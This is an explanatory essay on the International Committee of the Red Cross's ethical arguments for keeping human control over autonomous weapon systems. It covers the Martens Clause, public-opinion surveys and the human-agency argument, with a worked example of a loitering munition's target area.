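# The ICRC's ethical case for human control over autonomous weapons

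## The ICRC, the weapons and the documents

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Armed forces already use some, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that protects victims of war, has urged states since 2015 to agree limits on such weapons, citing humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons. Two of its texts matter most for the ethical reasons. In April 2018 it published a report (the 2018 report) on whether ethics, apart from law, requires humans to keep control over the use of force. In May 2021 it recommended a treaty that would, among other things, ban AWS that target people (the 2021 position).

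### The ICRC and its mandate

The ICRC began in 1863 as a committee that took up the proposals of Henry Dunant, a Genevan. Dunant had come across the battlefield of Solferino by chance and found thousands of wounded men lying without help. In his book about Solferino, he proposed that army medical services be neutral and carry a distinctive emblem, and that volunteers form relief societies in peacetime. In August 1864 states adopted a convention on wounded soldiers. It was the first part of what is now international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part.

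The ICRC is legally a private Swiss association of 15 to 25 members, all Swiss citizens, who choose their own successors. It also has international legal personality and a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. Article 4 of the *Statutes of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) charges it with working for the "faithful application" of IHL, spreading knowledge of that law, and preparing "any development thereof". The last of these tasks bears directly on new weapons.

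The same words appear in the Statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which the states party to the Geneva Conventions (nearly all states) also adopted, so the ICRC did not simply give itself this role. To "prepare" the law, the ICRC looks for places where it falls short, brings experts together, publishes their findings and proposes rules. States then decide whether to negotiate and adopt them.

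The ICRC's work on blinding laser weapons is a successful example of this process. According to the ICRC's *The International Committee of the Red Cross as guardian of international humanitarian law*, informal discussion began at a Red Cross conference in 1986, before anyone had used such lasers in a war. The ICRC convened several expert meetings and published their proceedings, and in 1995 states adopted a protocol banning the weapons. The ICRC considers its own contribution decisive, and the order of events is consistent with that. On landmines, it had a different kind of authority, because its surgeons had operated on victims and it ran artificial-limb centres in 34 countries.

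When the ICRC objects to a weapon, it does so as a body that governments themselves asked to look after international humanitarian law, that works on most battlefields, and that takes no side in wars. It has no vote, however, and its opinions are not binding. In the case of autonomous weapons, it also lacked a kind of evidence it usually has, the injuries of patients, because it knew of no army using such weapons, other than mines, against people. Its campaign against blinding lasers, which also began before the weapons were used, is therefore a closer precedent than campaigns against weapons already in use.

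### The forum in Geneva

Most of the diplomatic argument has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. Existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The treaty has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Observers also take part, including states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). The ICRC makes statements at CCW meetings and submits working papers.

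The CCW parties have discussed AWS since 2014, and since 2016 through a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding Guiding Principles. Supporters of a treaty hoped to open negotiations at the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban and settled for more talks. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

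### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The ICRC has used two working definitions of an autonomous weapon system. The one in its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) covers any weapon system with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

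ICRC (2021) instead referred to weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", and explained how they work. A person activates or launches the weapon. Its sensors then take in information from the surroundings, and when that information matches a "target profile", the weapon fires. A target profile is a generalised description of a target, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, or its speed and direction of travel. The user therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know beforehand what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

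The two wordings cover more or less the same weapons, but the later one adds a usable test of whether a person chose the specific target. A cruise missile is not an AWS, however long or far it flies, because someone chose its target. A remote-controlled drone whose operator chooses each target is not one either, even if it can fly itself. Software that only recommends targets to a human also falls outside the definition, although it raises some related worries.

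Several kinds of weapon already in use do meet the test, at least in some of their modes:

- Ship and base defences against missiles, rockets and mortar shells. At an expert meeting that the ICRC held in 2016, a speaker described the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, which guards military bases. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out from them the zones in which the system may fire. A commander decides when to switch it on and can switch it off at any time.
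- "Active protection" on tanks and other armoured vehicles. The Trophy system uses radar to detect an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, computes whether the grenade will hit the vehicle, and if so fires a burst of small metal balls at it.
- Some loitering munitions. These are armed drones that circle over an area until they find something to strike, and some have autonomous modes for use against radars and possibly vehicles.
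- Mines. A mine goes off under whoever or whatever sets off its fuse, long after the person who laid it has gone. The ICRC and others have called mines crude or rudimentary AWS.

Nothing in this list depends on artificial intelligence. A mine's fuse may respond only to weight. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, updated in March 2026, states that an AWS may be technically simple or complex and need not rely on AI. Machine learning still matters because it can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and explain, and a system that keeps learning in the field may no longer behave as it did in tests.

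The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of the 2016 meeting, reports that some participants objected to so broad a definition because it included existing weapons that states regard as lawful. One wanted a narrower definition as a basis for regulation. The ICRC answered that it was not proposing to prohibit everything within the definition. It wanted a category based on what the human does, so that nobody could avoid the discussion by calling a weapon "highly automated" when others would call it "fully autonomous". All three speakers in the session on definitions agreed that no clear line separates the two. The broad definition seems the better choice for an ethical inquiry. If there is something wrong with killing people by sensor and target profile, it is hard to see why the computer's sophistication should decide the question. But under this definition, any objection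 to autonomy as such also has to address existing systems such as the missile defences on a frigate.

Most AWS now in use fire at objects, stay in autonomous mode for short periods, operate where there are no civilians, and have a human supervisor who can intervene. Sentry guns, which guard some borders and bases, come closest to an exception because they can pick out human targets on their own. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each use of force by remote control, but manufacturers were already offering versions without that step. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. The ICRC has said the same, except for anti-personnel mines, which its definition of AWS includes.

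### The rules of war that apply

Ethical and legal objections to AWS run close together, and four pieces of IHL come up again and again.

The first, distinction, requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military objectives by nature. A hotel becomes one only through use, such as when troops live in it, and stops being one when they leave.

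Combatants also gain protection when they are wounded, sick, captured or surrendering. They are then *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. A combatant can become *hors de combat* within seconds, and the signs are not standardised. Some states, including Belgium and France, read a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, read it as a wish to talk.

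Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders have to make this judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee. There is no formula for it, and the expected harm and the expected advantage both change as people move and the battle develops.

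Under the rules on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

All of these duties fall on people, because a weapon cannot comply with the law or break it. With a rifle or a guided missile, the user judges a particular target at a particular moment. In the ICRC's reading, the user of an AWS has to judge when activating it whether every strike it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers the strike, across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. That is manageable for a system that fires only at incoming rockets over open sea for ten minutes. It is much harder in a town, where a truck full of fleeing civilians could match the target profile.

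### How the ICRC made the 2018 report

The report came out of a two-day round table at the ICRC's Humanitarium in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017. The ICRC invited 14 outside experts. The philosophers included Robert Sparrow of Monash University, Alexander Leveringhaus and Anders Sandberg of Oxford, and Wendell Wallach of Yale. The experts also included Heather Roff of Arizona State University, who works on the ethics of war, and Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, who works on artificial intelligence. Others came from robotics, design research, and the UN's disarmament office and disarmament research institute. Mary Wareham came from Human Rights Watch, which was already campaigning for a pre-emptive ban. The list of participants includes no government delegates, whereas 20 states had attended the ICRC's expert meeting the year before.

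Neil Davison, of the arms unit in the ICRC's legal division, wrote the report. It combines a summary of the discussion with additional research. According to a note in the introduction, the conclusions are the ICRC's and do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. Davison uses phrases such as "some argue" and "many take the view" to report positions from the debate, which the ICRC may not share, and "from the ICRC's perspective" to state the organisation's own position. Quite a few of the stronger moral claims are positions reported from the debate.

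Several of the participants had also written literature that the report draws on. Davison cites five works that Sparrow wrote or co-wrote and two by Leveringhaus, mostly for arguments against AWS or for limits on them. Ronald Arkin, the American roboticist who is the best-known defender of such weapons, appears in two footnotes, once for his argument that they could spare civilians and once for an opinion survey. He is not on the list of participants. His absence does not make the report's arguments any worse, and Davison does set out the claim that machines might cause less harm than soldiers. But that claim seems to come mainly from the literature, without Arkin there to argue for it or answer objections.

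### The main ICRC documents, 2011 to 2026

- 2011: first public expression of concern about AWS.
- March 2014: *Autonomous Weapon Systems: Technical, Military, Legal and Humanitarian Aspects*, on an expert meeting.
- 13 April 2015: statement to the CCW Meeting of Experts.
- 11 April 2016: *Views of the ICRC on Autonomous Weapon Systems*.
- August 2016: ICRC report on the expert meeting of March 2016.
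- 3 April 2018: ICRC report on ethics and AWS (the 2018 report).
- 20 November 2018: *The Element of Human Control*, a working paper for the CCW.
- June 2020: *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.
- 12 May 2021: ICRC position on AWS, with background paper (the 2021 position).
- 2023: joint appeal with UN Secretary-General António Guterres for new international rules.
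- March 2024: ICRC submission on AWS to the UN Secretary-General.
- September 2024: report on IHL and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts.
- October 2025: ICRC (2025) position paper on AWS and IHL, first version.
- March 2026: ICRC position paper on AWS and IHL, updated version.
- June 2026: ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper.
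- 25 August 2026: renewed appeal with Guterres, the subject of ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.
- 28 August 2026: ICRC (2026) working paper on critical elements for a legally binding instrument.
- 8 October 2026: ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on AWS.
- 13 November 2026: ICRC (2026) views and recommendations for the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW.
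- 18 November 2026: ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement.
- 24 November 2026: ICRC (2026) statement by President Mirjana Spoljaric at the UN Security Council.

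## Public conscience and the Martens Clause

The ICRC works mainly with law, and most governments prefer to discuss new weapons in legal terms. To bring ethics into the debate, the ICRC needed a link between ethics and law. It found one in the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that comes from a declaration a Russian delegate read out at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899.

### From ethics to law

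The ICRC's 2018 report starts from the idea that a society first decides what conduct it will accept in war, and legal restrictions follow. These decisions change. Armies once regarded expanding bullets, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as acceptable. A few prohibitions, such as those on poisoning and on killing women and children, have lasted for centuries.

If law follows moral judgement, it can also lag behind it. When treaty drafters did not foresee a weapon, or their rules do not clearly address it, people may object to it on grounds that no legal text yet contains. The ICRC therefore warns against reducing the debate on AWS to whether the weapons can comply with current law.

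The Martens Clause provides that, in cases no treaty covers, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Nobody may therefore assume that a weapon is allowed just because no treaty forbids it. The ICRC calls the clause a "safety net for humanity". If humanity and conscience protect people where treaties do not, then moral objections to a new weapon bear on what the law about it should become.

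Societies condemn some weapons before they ban them, but this does not tell us which condemnations should become law. France raised a related point at a CCW session in November 2017. *Losing control* (Acheson, 2017) reported that France considered IHL sufficient to deal with AWS and asked why states would need to codify ethical rules beyond it. Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur answered that applying the rule of proportionality requires values that the rule itself does not supply. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC answered that existing law was sufficient as a starting point, but that if each state reviewed new weapons alone, some would restrict AWS and others would go ahead with few limits.

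Lawand gives a good reason for common rules, one that doesn't depend on ethics. Lambert's answer shows that existing law already depends on moral judgement, but not that the law has a gap. The ICRC needs the Martens Clause to show that.

### Where the clause came from

The Martens Clause arose from a dispute at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference over the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Ticehurst (1997) recounts in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that the large military powers wanted to be able to execute them as irregulars, while smaller states wanted to count them as lawful combatants. Fyodor Martens, the Russian delegate, proposed a declaration that inhabitants and fighters would remain protected by the principles of international law until states agreed on a more complete code. The Belgian delegate, who had objected to some of the draft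 articles, then voted for them.

Some scholars doubt that this was a fair compromise. One of them, Rotem Giladi, thinks Martens was serving the interests of an expanding Russian empire and presenting them in humanitarian terms. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), which argues for banning autonomous weapons under the clause, quotes him.

States repeated the Martens Clause in the Hague Convention of 1907 and put a version into each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, to make clear what would still bind a state that withdrew. In 1977 they gave it more prominence by putting it in the first article of Additional Protocol I. That version protects civilians and combatants under established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The preamble of the CCW also contains the clause. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court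 of Justice counted the clause as customary law. The judges called it an effective means of addressing rapid change in military technology, but they did not explain how it works.

### Whether the clause can outlaw a weapon

Lawyers accept that the clause is part of the law but disagree about what it does. On the narrow reading, it only reminds states that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain took this view before the court in 1996. It argued that the lack of a treaty ban did not prove nuclear weapons lawful, but that anyone who thought them unlawful had to point to a rule of customary law. Russia went further and called the clause redundant, arguing that the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code of the laws of war.

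On the broad reading of the Martens Clause, a weapon that fails the test of humanity or of public conscience is unlawful even if no treaty or custom forbids it. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg came close to this view in 1948, when it said the clause made humanity and public conscience part of the "legal yardstick" for cases that specific rules do not cover. The jurist Antonio Cassese took the intermediate position that lawyers should interpret a doubtful rule in line with humanity and public conscience.

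The wording seems to favour more than the narrow reading. The clause names three sources, and if humanity and conscience add nothing to custom, it is hard to see why the drafters listed them. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued similarly in his dissent from the 1996 opinion. He also pointed to the Belgian delegate of 1899, who apparently believed the declaration gave the protection missing from the articles he disliked.

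The broad reading is hard to apply because someone has to determine what public conscience dictates. The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood considered public conscience too vague to be the basis of a separate rule of law. Shahabuddeen's remedy was to rely on authoritative sources such as UN General Assembly resolutions, which makes the test more definite but returns the decision to governments. Ticehurst, by contrast, hoped the clause would let others influence the law. Treaties and custom depend on consent, so the states that own a weapon can prevent a ban by withholding theirs. Powerful states therefore have a reason to read the clause narrowly, since a broad reading could weaken that control.

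In *Out of the Loop*, the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) applied the sceptical view to AWS. They saw the clause as a failsafe for gaps in the law and thought few gaps were left. Treaties on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions already limit what their parties may mount on an AWS, and the general rules on distinction and proportionality govern the use of every weapon. They called the likelihood that a weapon would comply with all of that law and still be unlawful under the clause "exceptionally low". Human Rights Watch replied that existing law covers AWS only in general terms, because the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined a machine that decides for itself when to use force.

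The two sides mean different things by a gap. For Schmitt and Thurnher, it is a danger that no rule addresses, and many rules already address danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch means a question that no rule answers, and no treaty expressly settles whether a person must make the decision to kill. A sceptic can still reply that states have left that question open and may do as they like until they settle it. In 1996 Britain told the court it was axiomatic that a state's conduct is permissible where no rule prohibits it.

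In the 2018 report, Davison notes the debate over whether the clause is a "legally-binding yardstick" or an ethical guideline but does not take a side. He claims instead that humanity and public conscience have driven states to negotiate treaties on weapons. The ICRC had been bolder in its 2006 guide to the legal review of new weapons, which Human Rights Watch quotes. There it said that a weapon not covered by existing rules would be contrary to the clause if it contravened the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. By 2025 the ICRC was more cautious still, and left the clause out of its position paper on AWS and IHL.

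Because of this caution, the 2018 argument cannot show that AWS are already illegal. But the sceptics' best objection does not apply to it, because someone could agree with everything Schmitt and Thurnher wrote about the clause and still want states to adopt a new ban. The ICRC instead has to show that objections based on the public conscience have led to law before, and that the public conscience does object to AWS.

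### Poison gas, blinding lasers and mines

For the first of these, the ICRC cites its own campaigns. In 1918 it described chemical weapons as "barbaric weapons" and appealed to states' "feeling of humanity". In 1925 states agreed to ban the use of gas in war, and wrote in the treaty's preamble that the general opinion of the civilised world had justly condemned it.

In its campaign against blinding lasers, the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity", and it welcomed the 1995 protocol as a "victory of civilization over barbarity". The campaign was explicitly linked to the Martens Clause. At an ICRC round table in 1991, the organisation's lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that states should take particular account of the clause when deciding on restrictions, and the European Parliament used its wording in a December 1995 resolution. Before the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the ICRC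 spoke of "landmine carnage". In the ban's preamble, the states that adopted it stressed the role of public conscience.

So moral revulsion came before the law in these cases, and with lasers it came before any use in war, but people were revolted by the weapons' effects. Gas burned lungs, lasers would have destroyed eyes, and mines took the legs of farmers and children years after a war had ended. An AWS, by contrast, may fire an ordinary bullet and leave an ordinary wound. In its 2018 report, the ICRC acknowledges that earlier debates focused on effects, whereas this one is about "process as well as results". In a post for an ICRC blog, Davison added that autonomy in targeting is a feature that designers could in theory give to any weapon, not a category of weapon like the ones states have banned.

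Mines are the closest of the three to AWS, because the person who lays a mine does not choose who will set it off. But the ICRC's appeals were about the injuries. The missing human decision mattered because it helped to cause them, not because a soldier was wronged when nobody had decided to kill him in particular. In the laser campaign, the ICRC used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War to make people feel what permanent blindness would mean. A photograph could not make people feel what is wrong with AWS if the wrong lies in how the decision came about.

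According to the ICRC, soldiers' worries about the risk to their own troops were critical in the debate on lasers. Some armed forces, by contrast, expect autonomous weapons to protect their troops.

The ancient rule against poison, which the 2018 report mentions in passing, may be a better precedent. Death by poison is not always worse than death by the sword, and part of the objection seems to have been to the manner of killing. The ICRC does not develop the point, and poison can also cause terrible suffering, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

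The ICRC also cites the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose preamble calls their use abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Although 122 states adopted the treaty, no nuclear-armed state has joined it. If the same happens with AWS, an appeal to conscience could produce a treaty that most states accept but the main producers ignore.

### What surveys have found

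People who attended the ICRC's 2017 round table, including the roboticist AJung Moon, had produced much of the survey evidence in the 2018 report. In *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011) asked people for their views on armed robots and their reasons. According to the ICRC, 81% were against AWS and 10% in favour, while 53% were against remote-controlled drones and 35% in favour. People who objected wanted to keep humans responsible, doubted that the technology would be safe for civilians, or thought that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. The comparison with drones is the most useful part because a general dislike of war, or of armed robots, cannot explain the 28-point gap in opposition.

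Moon also led the next survey. Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) gives the results of an online questionnaire in 14 language versions that anyone could fill in. It drew 1,002 people from 54 countries (the ICRC gives the number as 49, which leaves out the five countries with the most respondents). More than a third came from the United States and Canada. The Open Roboethics initiative found that:

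- 71% would rather their own country used remote-controlled weapons than AWS in a war, and 60% would rather be attacked by them;
- 67% wanted a ban on all types of AWS;
- 56% said that nobody should develop or use AWS;
- 34% picked "humans should always be the one to make life/death decisions" as the main reason for rejecting AWS, more than picked any other.

The ICRC quotes the 67%, but that figure comes from a conditional question. Respondents chose from land, sea, air, all or none when asked which types they felt most strongly should be banned *if* certain types were to be banned. The 56% is the better measure of opposition, because it comes from a direct question about whether states should develop or use AWS at all. Neither figure describes the world's population. In Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*, the organisers wrote that they had not collected a representative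 number of responses from all 54 countries, so the headline's reference to a global majority goes further than the data support.

The polling company Ipsos has put the question to much larger samples, with about 11,500 people in its first round and 20,505 in the 2020–21 round. The figures for the later rounds come from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

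| Ipsos round | Countries | Against | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 25 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

Average opposition was stable between the last two rounds, but it varied widely by country. In 2017 it ranged from 69% in Russia to 31% in India, with the United States at 45% and China at 36%. The Defense Post's *Opposition to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Remains Strong* reported that by 2020–21 opponents outnumbered supporters in every country surveyed except India, and that opposition reached 76% in Sweden. The later rounds took place online, so they missed people without internet access, which matters most in poorer countries.

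The two later rounds were also commissioned, in their case by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. That does not make their results wrong, and they are close to the 2017 result. In the wording published by Human Rights Watch (2021), respondents were told that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, and that these differ from present-day drones. They were then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. The wording is fairly neutral, although mentioning the review hints that the weapons need reviewing. But it describes no particular weapon, so nobody can tell whether a respondent who said no was thinking of a robot hunting soldiers through a town or a gun that shoots down missiles.

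Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reported that, when people gave their reasons for opposing such weapons, 66% said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% said they would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failure. People could evidently give more than one reason, but the moral objection was more common than the concern about technical failure, which better engineering might remove.

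Soldiers seem to feel much as civilians do. In a 2013 poll of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% opposed the trend towards using AWS, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel, although a sample of that size can have included only a few of them. Ilse Verdiesen, who also attended the round table, compared the American public with civilian and military staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence in a 2017 master's thesis. The Dutch staff had less trust and confidence in AWS than in remote-controlled drones, and supported their actions less, but considered them equally fair. Verdiesen found that the military and the public were similarly concerned about human dignity.

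Verdiesen's study bears most directly on the ICRC's argument because it compared AWS with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. Any remaining objection to AWS therefore had to concern something other than consequences, and respondents named a lack of respect for human dignity as one of their main ones. The finding about fairness weighs against the ICRC's argument. If the Dutch staff had believed that an AWS wrongs the people it attacks, one might have expected them to call its actions less fair, but they did not.

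### Whether opinion can stand for conscience

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, has argued that such surveys overstate how firm the opposition is. He found that people's answers change with the scenario, and he criticised questions that ask about AWS "in a vacuum", with no explanation of the weapons' purpose. Millar and Moon (2015) partly agreed in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writing that people given no explanation may simply picture the Terminator.

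Millar and Moon thought that adding a scenario to a poll question could make the answers less reliable. Suppose that a pollster asks whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can answer from their views on terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. The same may happen when a question about autonomous weapons mentions terrorists or the lives of one's own soldiers. Such questions can also make people angry, and anger affects moral judgement. In one experiment they describe, people who had just watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager wanted harsher punishment for an unrelated act of negligence. They recommended asking about features specific to autonomous weapons, such as finding and killing targets without direct human intervention.

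That is sound advice for learning what people think of autonomy itself. But Horowitz's scenarios test how much the objection weighs against other things people want, which Millar and Moon's questions leave out. If people drop the objection as soon as the weapon would do something useful, it looks more like a preference than a dictate of conscience. However, people also give up real moral convictions when they are frightened or when their own side stands to gain, and nobody concludes from this that the convictions were wrong.

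At the CCW meeting of experts in April 2015, Horowitz presented survey results and said that public opinion is not the same as public conscience. In a statement to the meeting for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2015), Peter Asaro disputed Horowitz's conclusions but agreed with the distinction. The ICRC agrees too. In its 2018 report, it calls polls a "potential marker" of public conscience and cautions that ethics should not be reduced to them.

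Robert Sparrow, the philosopher from the round table, has tried to define public conscience as something other than public opinion. In *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), a post on an ICRC blog, he argues that polls are a poor source of law. The relevant public is the whole world, and no one has a reliable way to find out what most of the world thinks. Answers depend on wording, few people know enough about AWS for their answers to carry much weight, and opinion can change quickly, which would make the law uncertain from year to year. Asking experts instead does not help much, because people with expertise in new weapons tend to come from the countries building them and are often close to the military.

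Sparrow's proposal draws on theories of deliberative democracy. To convince others in an open debate, people have to offer reasons that others can accept, which pushes them away from narrow self-interest and towards the common good. The more varied the participants, the more confidence we can have in the conclusion. Sparrow therefore distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusion of an open and inclusive debate. He thinks that if the dictates of public conscience are conclusions of that kind, they are definite enough to be a source of law, and the broad reading of the Martens Clause becomes easier to defend. He does not claim to have shown that they rule out AWS.

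The account explains why a careful argument should count for more than a response to an online poll. It is less clear whether it settles what the public conscience holds, because someone has to decide when the debate has reached a conclusion. The debate on AWS has not reached one. By 2018 more than 30 states had raised ethical concerns or the Martens Clause at CCW meetings, but the ICRC's list of these states includes France, which saw no need for ethical rules beyond IHL, and India, whose public is the most favourable to AWS in the Ipsos polls. In November 2026 the CCW still could not agree to negotiate a ban. Sparrow could answer that powerful interests distort that forum, since he says that entrenched interests can distort deliberation. But if advocates may discount anyone who disagrees with them as an interested party, they can claim that the public conscience supports almost any cause.

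Human Rights Watch counted statements by governments, religious leaders, Nobel laureates, scientists and companies as evidence of public conscience, alongside the polls. Most of these statements gave reasons, which makes them closer to deliberation than polls are. But not all of the reasons were about conscience. The 2015 open letter from AI researchers warned mainly of an arms race and of weapons as common as Kalashnikovs, and the AI company DeepMind voiced particular concern about global stability. Someone who supports a ban for such reasons could accept AWS if they were rare and well controlled.

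If Sparrow is right about what public conscience is, the number of objectors matters less than whether their reasons hold up under argument. In both the Open Roboethics survey and the Ipsos poll of 2020–21, the reason people chose most often for objecting was that a machine should not make the decision to kill.

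## Human agency: who decides on the attack

The ICRC's ethical argument also begins from the view that a machine should not decide to kill. In the 2018 report, the ICRC called the need to retain human agency one of the central ethical arguments for limiting autonomy in weapons, and in a summary for its blog it ranked this concern first. "Agency" here has its dictionary meaning of people's capacity to act of their own volition. The worry is that an AWS could kill someone nobody had decided to kill.

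### The steps of the argument

The ICRC did not set the argument out formally, and its parts appear in several sections of the report. Put together, they run like this:

1. A human must make any decision to kill, injure or destroy.
2. A human decides on an attack only if their intent reaches that particular attack.
3. A person who activates an AWS does not know which target it will strike, where or when, so their intent reaches each attack only in a general way.
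4. As this connection weakens, the person decides less and less, and beyond some point the decision has in effect passed to a machine.

If all four are true, some uses of AWS are wrong even when every strike is lawful.

Many states and experts accept that a human must decide on an attack. Germany, for example, told a CCW meeting in 2016 that an autonomous system must not decide alone over life and death, with no possibility for a human to intervene. The usual reason is that machines do not think or perceive as humans do, so it is hard to see how letting a machine choose a target could respect human values.

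How closely a person's intent must be connected to an attack is open to dispute. On a strict reading, a person has to intend each attack separately. The ICRC reports this as one position in the debate, which holds that people may delegate the execution of a task to a machine, but not the decision to kill or injure. No AWS could meet this standard, because nobody picks its targets one by one. In its own conclusions, the ICRC asks only for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack, and says that this does not necessarily exclude autonomy. This looser standard can allow a frigate's missile defences, which the strict one would forbid, but it is less clear because someone has to explain what counts as sufficient.

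The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects to all talk of machines deciding. He argues that an AWS only executes targeting rules that people have programmed into it, and that critics who fear its "decisions" are treating a tool like a person. The ICRC is fairly careful about this. It often puts the word "decision" in quotation marks when it means a machine's, and it describes the delegation as functional. Its argument also holds if machines decide nothing, because it requires only that no human decided on the particular attack, which can be true of a weapon as simple as a tripwire.

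### One armoured vehicle, or any armoured vehicle

In the ICRC's example, a commander using an ordinary weapon can order an immediate strike on a specific armoured vehicle at a specific street corner. The user of an AWS instead gives the weapon a technical signature, an area and a period of time.

Suppose an officer sees an enemy armoured vehicle at a street corner and orders a strike on it. On another day, the same officer launches a loitering munition with a single warhead, set to strike any vehicle that matches that type's signature within an area of 20 square kilometres over the next three hours. The last reconnaissance flight counted eight such vehicles in the area.

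| What the officer knows | Strike on one vehicle now | AWS active over 20 km² for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Which vehicle | The one in view | One of the eight, or another that drives in |
| Where | At that corner | Somewhere in the 20 km² |
| When | Within moments | Some time in the three hours, or never |
| Who is nearby | Whoever the officer can see | Unknown |
| Why that vehicle | The officer's reason, such as that it blocks a road | It was the first to match the signature |

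If the weapon is equally likely to find any of the eight vehicles first, each has a one-in-eight chance of being the target. The officer knows much less about place and time. The 20 square kilometres contain 50,000 patches the size of a street corner (20 metres by 20 metres), and the three hours contain 180 minutes. The strike could therefore happen at any of nine million combinations of patch and minute, compared with one for the strike on the vehicle in view. Some of the nine million are far likelier than others because vehicles mostly keep to roads.

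If the officer tightens the limits to two square kilometres and ten minutes, there are 50,000 combinations. With 200 metres by 200 metres and one minute, there are 100. As the limits tighten, the number falls gradually towards one, and nothing marks the point at which the officer starts to decide on the attack.

The example also shows that how much the user knows depends on more than the weapon's design. The ICRC says that the user of an AWS, by definition, will not know exactly which target it will attack. But if the reconnaissance flight had found only one matching vehicle, and no other could arrive in time, the officer would know which vehicle the same munition would hit if it hit anything, and the attack would be very close to an ordinary strike.

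### Mines, cruise missiles, barrages and missile defences

The ICRC suggests that laying a mine is a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill and injure, because the person who lays it does not choose the victim. If a soldier instead watched the road and set off the same charge by wire, the explosion and the wounds would be the same, but someone would have looked at the victim and chosen to attack.

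In *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, who attended the ICRC's round table, called a landmine "operationally autonomous" but noted that it is a mechanical device, whereas a killer robot takes in information, analyses it and acts on the result. This difference has limited bearing on the agency argument. Better analysis inside the weapon, which a pressure fuse cannot provide, makes it more likely to hit the kind of target its user had in mind, but it does not mean that the user has considered the particular person or vehicle.

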